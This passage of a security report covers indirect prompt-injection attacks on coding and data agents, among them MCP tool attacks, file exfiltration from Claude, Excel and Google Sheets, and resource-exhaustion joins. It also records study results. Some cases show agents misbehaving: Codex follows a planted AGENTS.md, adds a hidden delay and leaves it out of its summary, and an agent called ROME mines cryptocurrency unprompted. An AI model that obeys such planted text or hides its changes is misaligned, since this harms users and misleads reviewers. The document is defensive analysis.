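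LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

In agent data injection, the output is almost the same as if *A* had been trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

A model can still perform the user's task but use false information that an attacker planted. For example, if an analyst's workbook contains notes from a supplier, the supplier could end a note with punctuation that imitates the boundary between two records, then add a false record in which the analyst's finance department appears to confirm an exchange rate. The model may copy that rate into the program as company policy.

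Choi and colleagues found that planted text can mislead a model by imitating punctuation only approximately, whereas an SQL injection needs exact punctuation because a database follows strict rules. The attack can work even after the surrounding software has marked the punctuation as ordinary text. With data in JSON format, it succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time across six models. It succeeded up to 50% of the time against agent defenses that held ordinary injection to 0.7% or less. In a demonstration, a comment on a software project that falsely appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands.

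### Code execution over the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server gives an agent the name, description and input format of each tool. The agent usually makes fixed tool calls one at a time, but in a newer arrangement the model writes one program that calls the tools as functions.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, February 2026) compares the two arrangements and lists 16 classes of attack on the newer one. Ten are ways to influence the agent, such as misleading file names during its search for tools or false permissions in a tool's response. The other six are things that hostile code can do once it runs, such as sending data out or exhausting memory.

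They demonstrated four attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a database server that they had built to control access to doors.

In the simplest attack, the server included a file whose description contained an instruction to reverse the user's condition. When the user asked who had access to door C, the agent wrote a program that selected the records for every door except C, then reported that it had completed the task. Nothing crashed, and such a query would not have broken any sandbox rule.

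In another attack, a tool's description included an instruction to refresh the session immediately after connecting to the database. Refreshing made the connection invalid, so the model's program failed. Each time it failed, the model rewrote it following the same description, creating an endless loop.

A third attack used a false value. The user asked which doors Emma could open, but the tool that should have returned Emma's passkey returned John's. The program put the key into a correct query and listed John's doors. The harm came from data that arrived at run time, but the passkey was well formed and didn't change the query's structure, so a parameterized query would have returned the same wrong answer. Parameterization stops a value from changing a command's structure but doesn't check whether the value is true, so it wouldn't have caught the false exchange rate in ShiftMag's workbook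 either.

In the most serious attack, a tool returned a correct description of the database and then raised a planted error containing an instruction to create a new administrator with full access. The model followed the instruction when it repaired its program. The new program created the administrator, gave the account access to every door, and then ran the user's query. The sandbox permitted every function the program used to do this.

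Felendler and colleagues claim that this last attack works only when agents write code, because errors in the older arrangement are feedback that can't be executed. That seems too strong, since in Patel and Pai's tests, models that used fixed tool calls responded to error messages by calling an email tool with the attacker's address. Code does make the attack easier to miss, because a single rewritten program can contain both the unauthorized steps and the legitimate query.

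The study shows that these attacks are possible, but not how common or reliable they are. Felendler and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old models, on four cases they built by hand. They reported that success rates were consistent between the models but didn't give the rates. The attacker also had more control than a supplier with one workbook would have, because it controlled part of a server that the agent was using. The researchers' proposed defenses, which include a second model that checks errors for instructions, blocked all four attacks in every trial, but they weren't tested against adaptive attacks.

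### Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and invented packages

In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a drug. In the steered workbook, the user is the victim, and the added step may be something the assistant is normally allowed to do, such as uploading a file. A model that refused every forbidden request could therefore still send the rival's quotation to the supplier. The two attacks do share some techniques. Ye and colleagues, for example, used forged reasoning for both.

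An attacker who poisons training data changes the model itself before anyone uses it. The effect can reach people who have never opened a file from the attacker, and deleting the harmful document doesn't undo it. The supplier's text affects the model only through the context. A new conversation without the workbook is unaffected, unless the assistant has saved some of the text or the user has kept the generated code. The "poisoning" in *CodePoisonRAG* is more like the supplier's text, because it affects a collection that the model searches while it works.

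Models also sometimes import packages that don't exist, an error that researchers call package hallucination. An attacker can register a name that models often invent and wait for someone to install it, without planting any text in the model's context. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) uses the same term for a different attack, in which the attacker edits a coding agent's file of standing instructions so that the agent imports the attacker's package instead of a real one, such as the mathematics library numpy. The model hasn't invented this name, so improving its recall of real packages might not prevent the attack. A list of approved packages would block both attacks, provided that the agent can't add to it.

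## When the code contacts an outside address

A steered program that connects to an outside address can do harm by sending data out, as when the dishonest supplier's added lines send off the rival's quotation. It can also do harm by bringing in instructions or programs. If the chart program downloads the supplier's table of carton sizes and the download contains code, the sandbox may run something that neither the model nor the analyst has read.

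A program can easily send data out by uploading a file or by requesting a web address that contains the data, as in the 2023 test by Tom's Hardware. The request can be for an ordinary picture, and it sends the data even if no picture exists at that address.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data. With an assumption about how models behave, they make an argument with four premises:

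1. The system can read private data.
2. Text that an attacker controls can reach the model.
3. The system can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.
4. Models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from, so they sometimes follow the attacker's.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker can get the model to collect the data and send it out. If any of the first three is not met, the theft fails because the system has no data worth stealing, receives no instructions from the attacker, or cannot send out what it collected.

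The conclusion that removing one of the three conditions prevents theft doesn't depend on the model. That makes it more secure than the conclusion that all three are enough for theft, which depends on the fourth premise, and that premise could become less true as models improve. Willison therefore tells users to avoid combining the three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

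In practice it is hard to be sure that a condition is absent. For example, untrusted text can arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in February 2026, a researcher testing the company's security emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee started Claude Code with the attacker's text, so the attack used no poisoned document or web page.

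The private data may come only from the model's memory of the user. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got around the limits on a Claude tool that fetches web pages. The tool refused addresses that the model had generated, but it would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and obtained the user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to spell them out through those links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links of this kind.

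Data may also leave by a route that doesn't look like a network connection. In his 2025 post, Willison mentions an agent that could read a stranger's public comment on GitHub, look up private code and reveal it in a proposed change. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary connections but could still leak data through the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI had fully fixed the leak by 20 February 2026.

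Vendors still usually remove the third condition, the ability to send data out, since an assistant that can't read private files or outside text isn't much use. Willison's 2025 post lists more than a dozen attacks on commercial products. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the way data got out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also limits outbound requests. It doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or making its answers wrong.

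### An upload to the attacker's account

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code interpreter network access. The default setting, "package managers only", let it contact only the destinations on a list called an allowlist. The setting was meant to let Claude install software packages, but the first entry on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address through which other software uses Claude.

*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows what an attacker could do with that entry. The user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains planted instructions. Following them, Claude reads the user's last conversation, saves it as a file in the sandbox and writes a short Python program that uploads the file to Anthropic's file-storage service. Every upload needs an access key, which determines whose account receives the file. The planted text includes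 the attacker's key, so the conversation goes to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it, but Claude then refused to follow the planted text for some time, apparently because the access key looked suspicious. Disguising the key didn't reliably prevent these refusals, but surrounding the malicious step with plenty of harmless code did. Rehberger gives no success rate.

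Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it was a model safety issue outside the scope of its vulnerability program. On 30 October it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one. Anthropic had already warned of the risk in its documentation and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger suggested a firmer remedy, letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

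The problem came back in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a folder of files on the user's computer. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring of AI products, demonstrated it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The user connected Cowork to a folder of real-estate documents and uploaded a Word file that posed as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. Hidden white text in 1-point type told Claude to upload the largest file available. Without ever asking the user for approval, Claude wrote a command that sent a loan estimate, including financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

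That demonstration used a Claude Haiku model. In another test, Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route after a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide. Opus 4.5 was known to resist planted instructions better than Haiku. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts either attack took.

On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and promised changes to Cowork's virtual machine. In May, Anthropic described the finished fix, a proxy (a program that checks outgoing traffic) that now runs inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's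 servers can't tell whether an upload came from Cowork or from any other customer's software.

This fix closes the known hole in Cowork. It is less certain whether the original hole, which Rehberger found in the code interpreter in ordinary Claude chat, is also closed. Anthropic's account of the fix doesn't mention that interpreter, and in May 2026 Anthropic's help page still listed "package managers only" as its default network setting.

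### What an allowlist permits

An allowlist checks a request's destination against a list of names, but an attacker can read the data if they control the account that receives it. In both Claude attacks, the destination was on the list and the account belonged to the attacker. Anthropic writes that it used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations and now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant". An entry makes every function of the allowed service available to whoever is steering the model.

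Other companies have made the same mistake. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a case from 2023, and Willison later recorded two more, in a Salesforce sales assistant and in Google's coding tool Antigravity.

| Product | Allowed destination | How an outsider could collect data there |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard (2023) | Google's own domains | Anyone could run a small program on one of them |
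| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | A Salesforce content domain | The domain had expired, so researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity (2025) | webhook.site | The site logs incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page |
| Claude (2025) and Cowork (2026) | api.anthropic.com | Anyone with an account could store files |

Only the expired domain was a simple maintenance error. The other services worked as designed. Google could drop webhook.site from Antigravity's list with little effect on most users, but Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service, and a code interpreter can't install packages without reaching the sites that host them. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other entries on Claude's default list allowed similar attacks. GitHub, for instance, stores files for anyone who opens an account.

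Package sites also let programs in, as in the Sentry attack, because anyone can publish a package on the large public registries.

An operator can make an entry narrower by checking the account as well as the address, as Anthropic did. This is easiest for the operator's own service, since the operator issues the tokens. For someone else's service, the operator's proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and recognize that service's keys.

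### An image formula in Excel

A steered model can also send data out by writing a spreadsheet formula, which the spreadsheet program then evaluates. PromptArmor's *CellShock* demonstrated this in November 2025 on a test version of Claude for Excel. The user had built a confidential financial model and copied industry growth figures from an outside source into another sheet. Blue text on a blue background claimed that Claude could call an image generator with Excel's IMAGE formula, which loads a picture from a web address.

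The user asked for a summary of the financial model against the industry figures, with a visualization. Claude read the confidential figures and wrote an IMAGE formula whose address contained a summary of them. Excel requested the picture, a single white pixel, from the attacker's server, and the revenue projections, cash-flow growth and operating margins appeared in the server's log. Excel made this request from the user's computer, so network limits on a separate code sandbox would not have stopped it.

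Claude asked for permission, but the request was for an action called "Add visualization" and didn't show the address. Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service, but it gave no warning here because the user had created the workbook on the same computer. In some runs Claude also removed the evidence. It inspected the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the blank as an error and put an ordinary chart over the formula.

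Within a week, Anthropic added a fuller warning for content that can contact the network and made Opus 4.5 the default model. When PromptArmor tested the product again, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't show invisible characters that could carry data. Opus 4.5 resisted the attack much better, but the attack worked on Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select. Newer models have since replaced both, so the retest is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed today. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, an overview from May 2026, credits Anthropic with improving the warning. Even with the warning, though, a user can approve the formula and send the data.

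The overview also describes a nearly identical attack on Ramp Sheets, a spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant inserted the formula without asking for approval. Ramp resolved the problem on 16 March 2026. Excel and Google Sheets have several other formulas that load content from a web address, so a vendor that blocked only IMAGE would leave the others available to attackers.

### How often the visible answer looks normal

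The user in the Excel attack received the requested summary and sometimes a good chart. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a theft leaves the final answer looking normal. The test agent ran on Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software loaded the page into the context, which also contained a secret key. Text planted in the page told the agent to include the key in a web request, presented as a connectivity check.

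Lan and colleagues planted the text in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the key either whole or in four pieces. That made 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer showed no sign of the theft, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed them.

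Sending the key in pieces made the attack less reliable and harder to detect. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when the planted instructions were to send the whole key, and in 185 of 240 when they were to send it in pieces. Sensitive data was recognizable in the first request in 96.7% of whole-key runs and 26.3% of split-key runs. For the first three requests combined, the paper gives a split-key figure of 15.8%. This can't be right, because by the paper's definition it should be at least as high as the figure for the first request.

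Lan and colleagues then tested defenses on one of the most successful combinations, with 30 runs for each defense. The table shows the results for four of these defenses and for no defense.

| Defense | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking the page as untrusted data | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% |
| Both the labels and the instruction | 56.7% |
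| An allowlist of destinations | 0% |

With the allowlist on, the agent still tried to send the key in every run, but the software blocked each request. The researchers deliberately used an attacker's address that was clearly outside the list, so they did not test an attacker with an account on an allowed service. They acknowledge that attackers can send data through legitimate sites.

More strangely, the agent made no attempts at all when a filter for random-looking strings was active. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided writing such strings. But a filter that acts on finished requests shouldn't change how often the model writes one, unless the setup included information about the filter that the model could read.

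The 88.1% figure shouldn't be applied to current products. The model was small and old, the key was in plain view, and the developer's instructions contained almost nothing about security. The agent also used a fixed tool call instead of writing a program. The finding about normal-looking answers probably applies better to them, because sending a request doesn't change the summary, just as the supplier's added lines didn't change the analyst's chart. Anthropic similarly notes that after a theft of this kind, logs show only a successful, authorized request.

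### A script in Google Sheets

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* (May 2026) describes an attack that both fetched code from an outside address and sent data out. The extension was less than a month old and had more than 185,000 downloads. A user working on a financial model imported an outside data set that contained instructions in white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to help combine the data set with the model, it ran a script that the attacker controlled and hosted elsewhere. The script had all the permissions the user had given the extension.

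The script read the financial model and sent it to the attacker's server. It found a link to a budgeting spreadsheet in the stolen data, copied that workbook too, and kept following links until it had copied 12 workbooks. The user had turned off the setting that applied edits automatically, but the extension ran the script without asking for approval. Pressing the "stop" button didn't stop a script that was already running. The same access allowed the attacker to cover ChatGPT's sidebar with an imitation that could collect the user's prompts or passwords.

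The planted text had to work on ChatGPT only once. After that, the attacker's program selected what to steal without going through a model that could refuse.

PromptArmor reported the problem to OpenAI on 8 May, received an automated reply, followed up twice and published on 27 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then replied on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that OpenAI had missed the report because of a gap in its disclosure process, and that it had since removed the model's ability to write Apps Script, the language that automates Google Sheets. This blocks this route of attack as long as the ability stays off, but he didn't say whether the removal was permanent. He also promised a review of the extension's sandboxing.

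One commenter in the same thread objected that the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet, which makes it less surprising that ChatGPT did so. But the user had asked for help updating a financial model, not for ChatGPT to run a stranger's script or open other workbooks.

### Programs that arrive after the review

The attacker's script in the Google Sheets case was never part of the workbook. A demonstration of June 2026 used the same kind of separation to get past people and tools that check code before it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe it for 0DIN, Mozilla's network for research into AI security flaws. It works as follows:

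1. A developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running.
2. Claude Code installs the project's requirements and tries to use the program, which stops with an error message that names a setup command.
3. Claude Code runs that command, which the project's instructions also recommend.
4. The command starts a script that fetches a value from a record the attacker controls and runs the value as a command.
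5. That command gives the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's own permissions, including access to any keys stored there.

The developer's screen shows only two lines about initialization. This is the same technique as the planted error in the price workbook. The message looks routine because many legitimate programs require setup before first use.

If a project's code fetches content from an outside address and runs it as a command, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone what will happen on the developer's machine. The attacker can choose that content after the review. They can also replace it later without changing any file in the project, so comparing versions of the project won't reveal the change. A model that reads every file before running anything has the same limitation as a human reviewer.

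A scanner could catch this attack, although Hall and Engelbrecht say none ever would. The script in the project visibly runs whatever it fetches, and a reviewer or a code-checking tool could reject it for that alone. But many legitimate installers also download and run code, so a strict rule would block them too. A project can avoid this problem by recording a fingerprint of the exact file it expects and refusing any other. The reviewer can then examine that file, and the attacker can't swap it afterwards.

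Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that coding agents show developers what a command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches. This would help only if the agent ran the same copy it had shown, because an attacker's server could return something different the next time. Their post reports one successful demonstration but no success rate. Anyone who followed the project's setup instructions by hand would also have run the attacker's command.

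Better resistance to planted instructions may not help much against programs the agent fetches. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow an action without asking the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the second package steals data. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this, since fetching files before running tests is normal.

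### Harm without private data

Removing any one condition of the lethal trifecta is meant to prevent data theft, but a steered program can do other kinds of harm. If the analyst's sandbox contains nothing confidential, a fetched program can't steal secrets from it, but it can still use the sandbox's processors or attack other computers that the sandbox can reach. It might also find data that the operator didn't know was there. In the Mozilla demonstration, the developer wanted only to start a program, but the machine's environment could hold access keys for several services.

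| Harm | Needs untrusted text | Needs private data | Needs an outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a fetched program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasting computing time | Yes | No | No |

Cutting the outside connection prevents the harms in the first two rows, so operators have good reason to consider this restriction first. It doesn't prevent the harm in the third row. An endless repair loop like the one Felendler and colleagues caused would keep running, even in a disconnected sandbox with no private files, until it reached a limit on time or computing power.

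## When the code misuses computing resources

Resource misuse means using processor time, memory, tokens, money or shared database capacity for work the user did not want. When the aim is to run up the victim's bill, researchers call it "denial of wallet". *Persistent Billable State* (2026) applies the term to agents that call tools. It cites a 2021 paper on the same threat to serverless computing, where customers pay each time their code runs.

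An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), attacks on agents often make each request use a lot of computing resources instead, so a limit on requests per minute can miss them.

Code misuses computing resources when an outsider's text or data has added work that the user didn't ask for and wouldn't have paid for. A program that is slow because the model wrote it badly doesn't count, and neither does an expensive program that the user asked for. The bill alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

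### Expensive operations, loops and leftover jobs

A single operation can exhaust computing resources. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a data agent to compare every customer with every similar customer. The agent writes a query that matches a table of 30 million rows against itself, which could produce up to 900 trillion pairs. The query is valid SQL and breaks no access rule, but it runs out of memory. The request in their example comes from the user, but a planted note about checking for duplicates could lead a model to write the same query.

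A loop of many small steps can waste as much computing power. In another of their examples, an agent has to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and confirm that the answers match. For 37 defects in 1,000 items, SQL divides the whole numbers and drops the remainder, returning 0, while Python returns 0.037. The agent doesn't recognize the cause and keeps trying to reconcile the two. Felendler and colleagues also produced this kind of waste with an endless repair loop.

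Loops also become more expensive as they continue, because the model normally rereads the whole conversation at each round. If the context starts with *c* tokens and each round adds *d*, then over *n* rounds the model reads

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. Suppose the 400-row price workbook takes up 20,000 tokens and each failed repair adds 2,000. Fifty rounds then come to about 3.5 million tokens, and a hundred rounds to 11.9 million. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop the cost of each round from rising.

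An attacker can speed this up by making *d* larger. One attack in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) added between 64 and 512 KiB of repetitive text to a tool's response. At about four characters per token, 512 KiB is roughly 130,000 tokens, which the model would reread at every later step. Another inserted a 128 KiB message after the agent's tool calls, with instructions to keep complete records. That message arrived in the user's role, so the attacker had more control than a supplier with one workbook. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes an earlier attack, OverThink, that hid difficult decoy problems in retrieved content so that the model would spend tokens reasoning about them.

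The third mechanism is a job that keeps running after the task ends. A program can start a background process or add an entry to cron, the scheduler on many servers, and still return a correct chart. Wang and colleagues found that their most serious successful hijacks, which reached beyond the agent's own environment, could leave cron jobs that repeatedly carried out the attacker's actions. No hijack reached that far in DB-GPT, an open-source data agent that ran its code in an isolated container.

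### Planted data that contains no instruction

Suppose the dishonest supplier sends two tables, a price list and a delivery record, and the analyst asks for total spending by product. The model writes a program that joins the tables on the item code, pairing each row in one table with every row in the other that has the same code.

Each table has 50,000 rows. In the unaltered data, every code appears once in each table, so the join produces 50,000 rows. The supplier replaces the codes of the same 10,000 products in both tables with "PX-100". Each of those 10,000 price rows now matches all 10,000 delivery rows with that code.

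| | Honest data | Planted data |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in each table | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Rows with code PX-100 in each table | 1 | 10,000 |
| Joined rows from PX-100 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| All joined rows | 50,000 | 100,040,000 |

If a code *k* appears *a*ₖ times in one table and *b*ₖ times in the other, the join produces Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ rows. The supplier's effort grows in proportion to the number of planted rows, but the number of matches grows with the square of that number, so doubling the planted rows in each table would produce 400 million matches. At 100 bytes per row, even 100 million matches would need 10 GB, ten times the default memory of OpenAI's code interpreter. A database might add up the matches without storing them all, but it would still have to process them.

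The model is unlikely to notice the attack, because it usually reads only the column names and a few rows, and "PX-100" looks like any other item code. Neither file is unusually large. A reviewer sees the same routine join the model would have written for an honest supplier. A scan for planted instructions finds none because the attack, like ShiftMag's false exchange rate, uses only data.

Wang and colleagues warn that a few skewed values in a shared key can make a query use orders of magnitude more computing resources, and that agents have limited knowledge of how values are distributed. The number of rows a given join produces doesn't depend on which model wrote it. But Wang and colleagues tested only resource attacks in which the attacker wrote the request, so their results don't show how often planted rows would work.

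The program can catch the problem with little computation by counting how often each code appears before it joins the tables. It can also require each code to appear only once in the price list, and stop if one repeats. Either check also protects against accidents, since an honest supplier might give 10,000 miscellaneous products the same code.

An attacker who controls only one of the tables needs a value that is already common in the other, which could be a placeholder such as "N/A".

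### NVIDIA's test of Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a case in which the finished program itself wasted computing resources. NVIDIA's security testers set up a small project in the programming language Go that printed "Hello, World!". It depended on a library they had written to simulate a compromised package. They turned off internet access for the AI agent, Codex, and asked it to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

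1. The build step ran the library, as it would run any dependency.
2. The library looked for a setting that identifies a Codex environment. Without that setting it would have behaved normally, so a developer testing it on an ordinary machine would have found nothing wrong.
3. Having found the setting, it wrote an AGENTS.md file, which holds Codex's standing instructions.
4. Codex read the file and followed it. It added a five-minute delay at the start of the program.
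5. Codex also added a comment asking other AI systems not to mention the delay. The summary of the proposed change left it out.

The planted file also contained an instruction for Codex to ignore the user's request, and the finished program still printed "Hello, World!". The developer therefore got a program that lacked the requested change and took five minutes to start.

A waiting program uses very little processor time, but it occupies a machine that someone may be paying for by the minute. If a company's automated tests started this program 200 times a day, the delays would add up to almost 17 hours. Turning off internet access made no difference because the harmful step didn't need a connection.

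NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment", but argued that the ability to redirect an agent adds a new dimension to supply-chain attacks.

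OpenAI is right that the library didn't need Codex for access. The library was already running code, so it could have added the delay itself or edited the project's files. But Codex put the change into the developer's own source code, where it would remain after someone removed the library, and wrote a summary that concealed it. This matters most to teams that approve changes based on a summary. A reviewer who read the code would have seen the delay and an odd comment about AI summarizers.

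The post describes one scenario and gives no success rate, and the version of Codex is more than a year old. It is good evidence that an agent can hide wasteful code in a program, but it doesn't show how likely a current agent is to do so.

### Mining and runaway bills

An attacker could try to make money by steering an agent to mine cryptocurrency, which means performing calculations in return for digital coins. There seems to be no well-attested public case of planted text causing an agent to do this or causing computing charges to grow out of control, though some cases come close.

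- Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers ran the agent and gave it its orders themselves, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection.
- An experimental agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developers' graphics processors during training, according to SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned*. Nobody had told it to, and the researchers learned of it from a cloud provider's security alert.
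- Google found a planted instruction on a real website that directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google suggests the author may have wanted to waste resources or cause timeouts, but gives no evidence that it worked.
- SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes real websites that told agents to pay small fees, such as a false license fee for a Python library. When the security company Zscaler tested one of these attacks on 26 models, four paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

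Accidental overspending is much better documented. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The full catalog has 110 entries, including feature requests and known gaps, and retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Khan searched for projects with spending problems, so the catalog doesn't show how common such problems are.

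None of Khan's groups is for attacks. But a loop caused by planted text could look like an ordinary bug in a public bug report, and a developer who stopped it might never look for the cause. Attackers may also have little reason to mine cryptocurrency in a code interpreter's container, which has little memory and expires when idle. Stealing a cloud access key would usually be worth more.

### Limits on time, memory and money

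An operator can limit waste without knowing whether an attacker caused it.

| Limit | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Long queries and added delays | Many short runs |
| Memory | Oversized joins | Delays and most loops |
| Query cost | Expensive queries, before they start | Queries whose cost the database underestimates |
| Total spend | Long chains of model calls | Costs outside the count, such as a shared database |
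| Number of retries | Repair loops | A single expensive operation |

Whatever enforces a time limit has to run outside the program and be able to cancel anything the program has started. LAMBDA, one of the data agents that Wang and colleagues tested, had no way to cancel an individual query. In one run it tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table and stopped responding for 30 minutes. NVIDIA's greeting program should finish almost at once, so a one-minute limit would have exposed the delay the first time anyone ran it.

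Databases can estimate how much work a query will take before running it, and an operator can reject any query whose estimate is above a threshold. But the estimate relies on statistics about the tables, and the planted item code could make those statistics misleading, especially if the supplier's files are new. The operator should therefore also set a hard limit on a query's running time or on the number of rows it can produce.

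A spending limit works best if the software sets aside the estimated cost of each model call before making it, because an alert afterwards can't recover the money. With a single agent, Khan found that a four-line counter prevented overspending in all 30 runs. Several agents working at once are harder to control, because two can each check the budget, find a dollar left, and spend 80 cents. In Khan's test, uncoordinated agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a counter that let only one agent draw on the budget at a time never did. For reasoning models, the estimate also needs to include hidden reasoning, which providers charge for but a limit on answer length may not cover.

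Small payments can also fit under a spending limit. Zscaler suspects that this is why the malicious websites asked for $1 to $5. Requiring the user to approve each new recipient would be a better defense against such payments than lowering the limit.

The operator should count retries across the whole task. If the count restarts with each new error, planted text can keep the loop going by causing a different error each time. Even a strict retry limit won't remove a background process or cron job that an earlier attempt left behind, so the operator should delete the whole environment when the task ends. If the code has reached a machine outside that environment, someone has to find and remove the job there.

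## How often it works, and how far better models help

How strict those limits need to be depends partly on how often planted text succeeds. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Both that definition and the attacker's effort vary between studies. In some tests, the attacker uses one text unchanged, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker tunes the text against the particular model or defense. A model that follows 2% of untuned texts may therefore be easier to steer than one that follows planted text 20% of the time after a hundred tuned attempts.

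### Six data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang and colleagues tested four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent). They devised 14 attack techniques to make an agent do something unauthorized, return a wrong answer or waste resources. For each technique, a language model wrote five templates and fitted each one to five business databases, giving 25 payloads (texts that carry an attack) per technique and 350 in total.

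The researchers tested all 350 payloads on five of the systems and 275 on BigQuery, which writes only SQL. They then repeated the 350 on DB-GPT with each of three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests. They didn't change any payload after testing began, so the attacks were not adaptive.

The table gives success rates for four techniques in which an attacker plants content in the data. The first four columns show DB-GPT running on different models, and the last shows Databricks' complete product.

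| Planted content | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python or shell commands | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% | 0% |
| SQL | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| False claims of permission | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% |
| A false rule in a document | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% | 80% |

Each percentage comes from 25 payloads, so GPT-5.2's 16% for planted code means four successes. If the 25 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the payloads come from only five templates. On another technique, all four models scored exactly 20%, as would happen if one template worked on every database and the other four always failed.

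Changing the model affected which attacks worked more than it reduced the overall risk. Of the four models, GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting planted Python but one of the two worst at resisting planted SQL.

Databricks blocked all 25 payloads of planted code. A system that let through 10% of such attacks would still block all 25 about 7% of the time, so the result is good evidence of strong protection but not of immunity. The agent often cited a security or product policy when it blocked an attack, and Wang and colleagues conclude that policy instructions should stay in force throughout a session. They could only test the product from outside, so something besides those instructions may also have helped. Databricks accepted a false rule from a planted document 80% of the time, and BigQuery did so 84% of the time. Such a rule can put a wrong number into a program without adding any step that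 a security policy forbids.

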